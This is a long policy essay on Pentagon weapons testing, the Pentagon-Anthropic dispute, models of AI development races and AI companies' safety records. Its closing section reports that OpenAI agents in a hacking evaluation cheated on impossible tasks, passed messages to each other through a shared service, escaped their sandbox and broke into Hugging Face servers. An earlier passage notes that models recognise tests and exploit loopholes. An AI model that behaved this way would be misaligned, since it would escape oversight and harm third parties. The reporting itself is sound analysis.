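Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The office checks whether weapons, with or without AI, work in realistic combat conditions. It reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the managers of a weapons programme do not make the final judgment on their own product.

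On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

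Sources disagree about how large the Pentagon's testing office had been. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a staff of 94, including 82 civilians. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists authorised posts, some of which may have been vacant. The civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 put the starting number at 126, also citing GAO.

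By January 2026, cyber testing had regained nearly all its posts, but land warfare had only 5 of its original 19 and air warfare 6 of 14.

For several reasons, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, or programmes they lacked the expertise to assess, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth had stopped a support contract. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it did not report any faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

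Weapons bought through a faster route called the "middle tier" may get the least scrutiny. According to the lawmakers' letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Testing staff feared that the armed services might choose this route to avoid tests. AI developers have an especially good reason to want the faster route because AI changes so quickly.

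### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the department, which Trump had given the second name Department of War, in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the department would become an "AI-first" force, with commercial models for all three million of its civilian and military personnel. One of the strategy's seven leading projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

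The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and the department will favour suppliers that can meet this target. Hegseth described test and evaluation, among other procedures, as a possible "blocker", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot abolish the testing office, which exists by statute, but it could perhaps waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is a department policy.

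Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This applies the net-security premise to the whole department. The premise is more plausible for software that drafts supply orders than for software that selects targets, but the strategy covers both.

Hegseth also wanted AI models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts.

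### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The laws that allow such designations are meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

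The department relied on two separate legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude integrated into its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

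The September ruling did not reverse the San Francisco ruling, because it concerned a different legal basis. But it left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a supplier that withdrew its model during a war could endanger troops. Trump's June memorandum therefore requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system or alter it without the government's approval.

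Anthropic's position is strongest where the law is permissive. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons with senior approval, and the administration can rewrite it without Congress. A contract term would have restrained the military even if the directive changed. But such a term is a poor substitute for public rules, because the Pentagon can turn to a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions.

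### How safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers are replacing long-established safety standards with weaker ones of their own. They trace the established standards to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

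The paper's example of such a standard is the Safety Integrity Level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The first two columns below come from the paper. The third gives the number of consecutive trials a system would have to pass for testers to be 95 percent confident that it met the level's minimum.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure |
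|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | About 30,000 |

Software that should stop a drone's attack when friendly troops are in the way might face that situation 1,000 times a year. If the army will accept one failure in ten years, the software may fail once in 10,000 times, or 0.01 percent, which puts it at the edge of level 4. A system with failure rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 percent when n ≈ 3/p, or about 30,000 trials for this software. The trials must also resemble real combat, since 30,000 tests in clear weather would show little about how the software performs in fog.

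Developers' safety frameworks seldom contain numbers like these. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise goals such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", which define neither catastrophe nor its acceptable probability. They also object that developers test models on general tasks instead of using the traditional method of showing that a system is safe for one use in one setting. Red-teaming can reveal that a model sometimes misidentifies a vehicle, but not how often it will do so on a particular battlefield.

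Errors also build up when one AI system's output feeds another. If software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it and matches it to a target, and each step is right 95 percent of the time, all three will be right only about 86 percent of the time. The paper cites Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where its military relied on models with known weaknesses in Arabic. One program used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

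The argument is convincing about particular weapons but less so about AI developers. The developers' frameworks mostly address whether a model could help terrorists or escape control, so they were never a replacement for weapons testing. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many of those dangers as speculative, a position that is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Their paper compares testing methods but does not measure whether weapons tested in the newer way fail more often.

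They also reject human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. A commander might still reasonably ask whether the software makes fewer fatal mistakes than a tired soldier doing the same job.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also leads to deaths. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said the military has historically used too little AI. Trump adds in his memorandum that AI can protect troops and make attacks precise enough to spare civilians.

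Suppose a system that shoots down drones would save two soldiers a month, and testing it takes four months. Waiting for the tests would mean eight deaths that the system could have prevented. If there is a 20 percent chance that testing would catch a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, skipping the tests would lead to six deaths on average, so the army should deploy the system now. If the chance is 40 percent, the average rises to twelve, so the army should wait.

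The numbers are invented, but the balance will differ between a defensive system that troops need today and a program that draws up lists of people to attack. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this difference through its exemptions and its waiver for urgent needs. The harm caused by delay is therefore a good argument for using those exceptions, but a weaker one for cutting back the testing office.

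Supporters can also point out that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must still follow the law of war, treaties and safety rules (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm. But the law of war does not specify how often targeting software may be wrong. A commander's legal responsibility also depends on the information reasonably available to them, so one who trusted a mistaken recommendation in good faith may not have broken the law. Without good test results, a commander has little basis for deciding whether to trust the software.

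### Secrecy twice over

In a 2025 book, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls military AI a "double black box" because even experts often cannot explain why an AI system produced a particular answer, and the government uses the system in secret. Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies keep their models' details confidential, so an outsider who learned about a failed attack might still not be able to find out what went wrong with the software.

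The Pentagon has said very little about how it applies its rules. In 2023 a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore cannot tell how many autonomous weapons officials have approved or rejected. By 31 July 2026 the testing office's unclassified annual reports were also gone from its website, and the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August asked him to restore them.

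Some outsiders can still see more than the public does. Congressional committees and GAO's auditors have access to classified information, and the public knows the effects of the staff cuts only because of GAO's work. A model's developer may also learn how the military wants to use it, as Anthropic did during its contract talks. But a company that has accepted "any lawful use" has little say over those uses, and companies now know they could lose their military business if they object.

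## Does competition make developers take more risk?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company that insists on limits can lose business to suppliers that don't. Competition can put similar pressure on safety work. Suppose two developers each need three months to test a new model properly. If one skips the tests, it launches first and wins customers from the other, which then has a reason to skip testing too. If both skip testing, neither gains on its rival, and both launch untested models.

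Developers are also under pressure to be careful, since a company whose product causes a disaster may not survive it. Researchers have used mathematical models, and recently an experiment, to work out when the pressure to hurry is stronger.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, risks a race to the bottom in safety practices and regulation.

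### Teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with skill 1.4 and safety 0.8 scores 0.6, so it loses to a less skilled team with skill 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7.

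The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − h if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here h measures hostility between the teams. At h = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at h = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h to it, because a working AI of its own is worth h more than a rival's. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε/n on average. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

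s × h / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (h × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They choose less safety when there are more rivals or more hostility. A higher μ leads them to choose more, because skimping on safety gains a team little when skill matters most.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated with the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge.

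| Teams | Hostility (h) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's skill. A team that knows only its own skill cuts safety more the weaker it is, and even the strongest team is no safer than it would be without that knowledge. If all teams know each other's skill, the leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close behind.

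There are exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, the race is safer if teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own. More rivals can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With μ = 4 and h = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

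The model's result about knowledge is a poor argument against government reporting rules. In the model, the harm comes from rivals learning about each other's skill, but reports under Biden's order would have stayed confidential.

A binding safety rule could benefit even the teams it restricts. In the table's worst case without any knowledge, five hostile teams each choose s = 0.4. Because they all reduce safety equally, none gains an advantage, and each has a 20 percent chance of winning and an 8 percent chance of building an AI that works. If a law made all five completely safe, each would still have a 20 percent chance of winning, but its chance of building an AI that works would rise to 20 percent.

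Hostility, h, matters most for the argument about China. Officials who describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe are in effect claiming that h is close to 1. In the model, that belief makes both sides less careful even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race.

### When a safety rule helps

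Armstrong's teams choose only once, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. An unsafe developer saves money and, in the paper's main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but a setback may wipe out its gains.

Suppose the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way. If every developer cuts corners, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each may suffer a setback and lose its share. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent.

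| Risk of a setback from always being unsafe | What developers do without a rule | What is best for them as a group | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners | Slows progress and leaves them worse off |
| 33–78% | Cut corners | Be safe | Leaves them better off |
| Above 78% | Be safe | Be safe | None |

These thresholds depend on how much time safety takes. If cutting corners made a developer only 10 percent faster, the same formulas would put the thresholds at about 9 and 70 percent, so a rule would help over a wider range of risks. Someone who believes oversight causes little delay should therefore expect it to help more often. Adding competitors also widens the range by raising the upper threshold.

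When the prize is very far off, ordinary income matters more than winning, and developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would leave developers better off in some of these cases.

Supporters of looser rules can reasonably cite this work to show that a safety rule sometimes only slows progress. But its measure of welfare counts only the developers' gains and losses, and leaves out others who could be harmed, such as the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack. If those victims were counted, a rule would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

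### Restraint without a regulator

Competitors sometimes slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge about safety improves steadily. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, and they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

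These firms hold back because of the danger to their own profits. A cyberattack on a hospital could do great harm but cost the developer of the AI used in it very little. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses, as fines and liability are meant to make them do.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams see each other's skill and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching their rivals and responding. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic.

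*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI is on average worse for them than not reaching it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more dangerous on one side of that critical size and less dangerous on the other. This makes it hard to say in general whether a data-centre boom makes companies more careless.

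### A race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between research into more capable models, safety research and serving customers.

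Gan measures the danger of losing control of AI as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. The hazard adds up over time to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Delay gives safety researchers time to learn how to reduce the hazard later, but it also means more months of living with dangerous models.

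The three companies hurry for two reasons. The first is that they are competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all three, but each company considers only its own loss, a third of the total, when it chooses its speed.

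Together these forces determine how much a month's delay must improve safety before a company will accept it. If the three companies chose a speed together, they would wait whenever another month reduced H by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger, so it would need a reduction of 0.0075 even without a prize. Competing for the prize adds 0.075, so a racing company waits only if the month reduces H by at least about 0.083, which is 33 times what the group would require.

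Cutting research delays the end of the takeoff period by less than one might expect. If x percent of compute goes to research, Gan's formula for the length of the period, T months, works out as

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. At x = 25, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right side is 3.586, or 2 to the power of 1.84. T is then 12 × 1.84, or about 22.1 months. Halving the compute for research therefore adds only about four months. Research at a given stage still proceeds at 71 percent of its former pace. Total compute also doubles every six months, so the slower company has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

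The table shows what happens under different arrangements when safety research gets 5 percent of compute.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies follow a common limit that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
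| Three companies follow the common limit that is best for them | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and made the competition just strong enough to produce that behaviour. The 69 months and the 5.8 percent are results that depend on these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the best common limit reduces it to 3.8 percent.

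The 69-month limit would nearly halt capability research and would last far longer than the American lead over China. The 12-month limit is a more realistic guide to policy, though even that is longer than most estimates of the lead. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, so the results show the benefit only for three companies with no other rivals.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, in which companies promised to have their safety controls audited but accepted no limit on speed. Passing an audit does not make arriving early less valuable, so each company still has the same reason to hurry and the Accord does not slow the race.

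The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the companies would respond by speeding up, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute and leaving less for customers. With the same safety effort and a common speed limit, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

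Requiring developers to do more safety research need not slow capability research. In the companion study of how a single company should divide its compute, Gan found that moving chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period.

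The conclusion that audits do not slow the race follows almost directly from Gan's modeling assumption that safety work uses chips but takes no time. In practice, an auditor might find a serious fault, and the directors might delay a release until engineers had fixed it. The Accord allows the directors to do this but does not require it.

The model also cannot fit some plausible assumptions. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies settle on spending half their compute on research. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push them past that share. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so one would expect them to be lower, but they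 show how much the headline figures depend on a pessimistic assumption about the chance of catastrophe.

Competition still matters despite these failures. When the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months and competition is at its original strength, the companies put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

### An experiment with real people

Companies in these models calculate their interests precisely, which people seldom do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately.

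Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent and a third of the moves were unsafe, the winner faced a 20 percent risk. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs.

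Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither hypothesis. In the data used for the regressions, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time at both levels. They chose it 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent level, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved.

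The rules of the game help explain why a severe maximum risk deterred so few people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A single unsafe move would win the race outright, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even at the highest risk level, and would earn the player 99 units on average.

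Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe move when their rival had just made one, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their rival played safe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another.

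These findings are exploratory, so either pattern could have arisen by chance. A player's move also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the figure of 2.4 does not measure how much one unsafe move causes another. Both patterns need testing again with new participants.

Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks when they compete than when they work alone, which is the most important question here. Setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI accident could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. A person playing for a few pounds may also behave very differently from an executive with a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

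*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game, in races of up to five companies. The models behaved very differently, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but could not keep track of the race, so these results are weak evidence about how real companies would respond to more rivals.

### From races to particular rules

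None of this research compares developers before and after a government repealed a rule. Applying it to American deregulation requires asking how each rule affected competition between developers.

Biden's reporting requirement did not set a minimum level of safety, limit the speed of development, or give companies information about their rivals, so in these models, repealing it would barely change each company's incentives. Any added danger would come from officials knowing less, but none of the models includes officials who learn about a threat and act on it.

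California's law is more closely connected to the models because its penalties for breaking a published safety framework give rivals some reason to believe a company's promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include such commitment devices among the policies that can help. If Congress or a court displaced the law, companies would find it harder to trust each other's restraint. But the penalties are small, so the law now gives them only limited grounds for that trust.

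The largest benefits in the models come from rules that make every competitor safer or slower at once. The United States has never had such a rule for frontier developers. New York's original RAISE Act came close, but legislators dropped its ban on unreasonably risky AI models. The models are therefore more useful for judging what the country might lose by refusing to pass strong rules than what it lost by repealing weak ones. For the break-even test, they give a reason to expect a higher risk of harm without a strong common rule, but they don't provide a reliable figure for the increase.

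An American rule would also leave Chinese companies free to continue. In Gan's closest equivalent, one of the three companies nearly stops its research and the others do not have to. The others slow down only partly, from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point fall is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The restrained company also becomes much less likely to win the prize. If the prize is a commercial market, a government might accept that loss in return for more safety. If it is military superiority, whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be, which is an assumption in the race models.

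## How have AI companies behaved under looser rules?

AI companies' safety record since January 2025 is mixed. The leading American developers have published fuller safety plans and kept testing their models, but they have also weakened promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. If competition pushes developers to take risks, companies should have become less careful as the federal government stepped back, but it is much harder to say what part deregulation played in any of this.

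### What would count as evidence

A researcher could compare the same companies before and after a rule changed, companies under different rules at the same time, or different states and countries. Combining these comparisons works best. Suppose developers covered by a new disclosure law raise their average transparency score from 40 to 55, while similar developers outside the law go from 40 to 50. The covered developers would probably have gained ten points anyway, so the law's estimated effect is five points rather than fifteen.

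This method is hard to apply to frontier AI. Trump's revocation of Biden's order affected every American developer on the same day, so no American company remained under the old policy for comparison. Comparing states doesn't help much either, because a developer normally sells the same model in Texas and California. California's law does treat companies differently by size, but the largest developers differ from small ones in many other ways.

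The federal change was also small. The reporting duty in force was a one-off survey, so even a perfect study might find that ending it had no effect, and that would reveal little about repealing a strong rule. As federal rules loosened, the same companies faced stricter rules from other governments. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026.

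Counting accidents is even less reliable. The number that the public hears about is roughly

reported incidents = uses × chance of an incident per use × share reported

If AI use triples and the share of incidents that companies disclose doubles, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold, even if each use is as safe as before. Use, capability and disclosure have all grown since 2024. Greater capability can raise the chance of an incident regardless of what the law requires. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws cannot escape through one, even if its developer is careless.

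### Safety plans, transparency and weakened promises

Three recent projects scored AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated how much companies disclose about their data, computing, models and users. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies' safety practices more broadly.

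| Project | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Up to 100 points for disclosure | Average of 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, graded from A to F | Best grade C+, three companies failed |

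The safety frameworks scored badly partly because Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades of practice. Even so, a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would score 54 percent, three times the median. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as important as pausing development, and some had made their commitments vaguer over time without clearly justifying the change.

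These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so they can understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. Watchdogs can allege that a company broke a promise, as the Midas Project did against OpenAI in February 2026, but the public may never learn whether they were right. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

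Companies also publish many test results that outsiders cannot check. Wan and colleagues found that developers often left out details needed to repeat a test. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may do better on the test than in real use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) consider Anthropic's disclosure the most cooperative of any developer, but they point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the company redacted key sections of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

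Several AI companies' transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, as critics of deregulation would expect, but changes to the index make the two years hard to compare. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two, according to a summary of the index by Stanford HAI, a university institute. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies that scored poorly, including xAI. They also had to look for information themselves on six companies that did not submit their own reports, as every company scored in 2024 had done.

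Two other results count against blaming Washington. The French company Mistral lost 37 points, more than any American company, while the EU was bringing in stricter rules. And the average score was only 37 in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order, so companies were about as secretive before the order as after Trump revoked it.

More worryingly, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, as one would expect from the race models. Federal deregulation may have contributed, but no federal rule had ever required a pause.

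The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and its reviewers decided how to weigh the evidence, so another panel might have graded differently. The differences between companies are still informative. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a four-point scale, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both were under the same federal policy, so that policy cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. Mistral came last despite Europe's stricter law.

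### Has testing become shorter?

There is little good evidence about how long companies test their models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones, but the report relied on anonymous sources and covered only one company. The earlier models also included GPT-4, which OpenAI released before Biden signed his executive order on AI, so testing may have become shorter while federal oversight was growing.

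The number of days spent testing a model is an imperfect measure of thoroughness. Automated tests can now do in hours what once took people weeks. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often recognise that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A month of testing may therefore reveal less about a model today than it did in 2023.

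The timing of tests also matters. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. A company can test a model thoroughly before public release and still have exposed itself and others to danger months earlier by using it internally.

### Have disclosure laws made a difference?

The timing of new safety frameworks is the best sign that laws affect disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. But some still lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. These gaps are unsurprising because California's law lets each company decide how strict its framework is.

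The laws are not the only reason companies have published and updated their frameworks. Twelve companies had already published frameworks after a 2024 summit of governments and developers in Seoul, when no law required them to. Some would presumably have updated theirs anyway as their models improved.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on transparency than those that did not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use a model, and little from how the company built it. This is only a correlation. A company that already discloses a lot gives up less by signing, so the code may have attracted open companies without making any company more open.

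The public cannot yet use California's incident reports to judge how AI companies have behaved, because it cannot see them. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess the new transparency laws.

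### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model acting on its own with software tools, had to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet, but they could all reach a shared internal service that supplied software.

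Some of the tasks were impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in the shared service. They also found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says they used exposed login details and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

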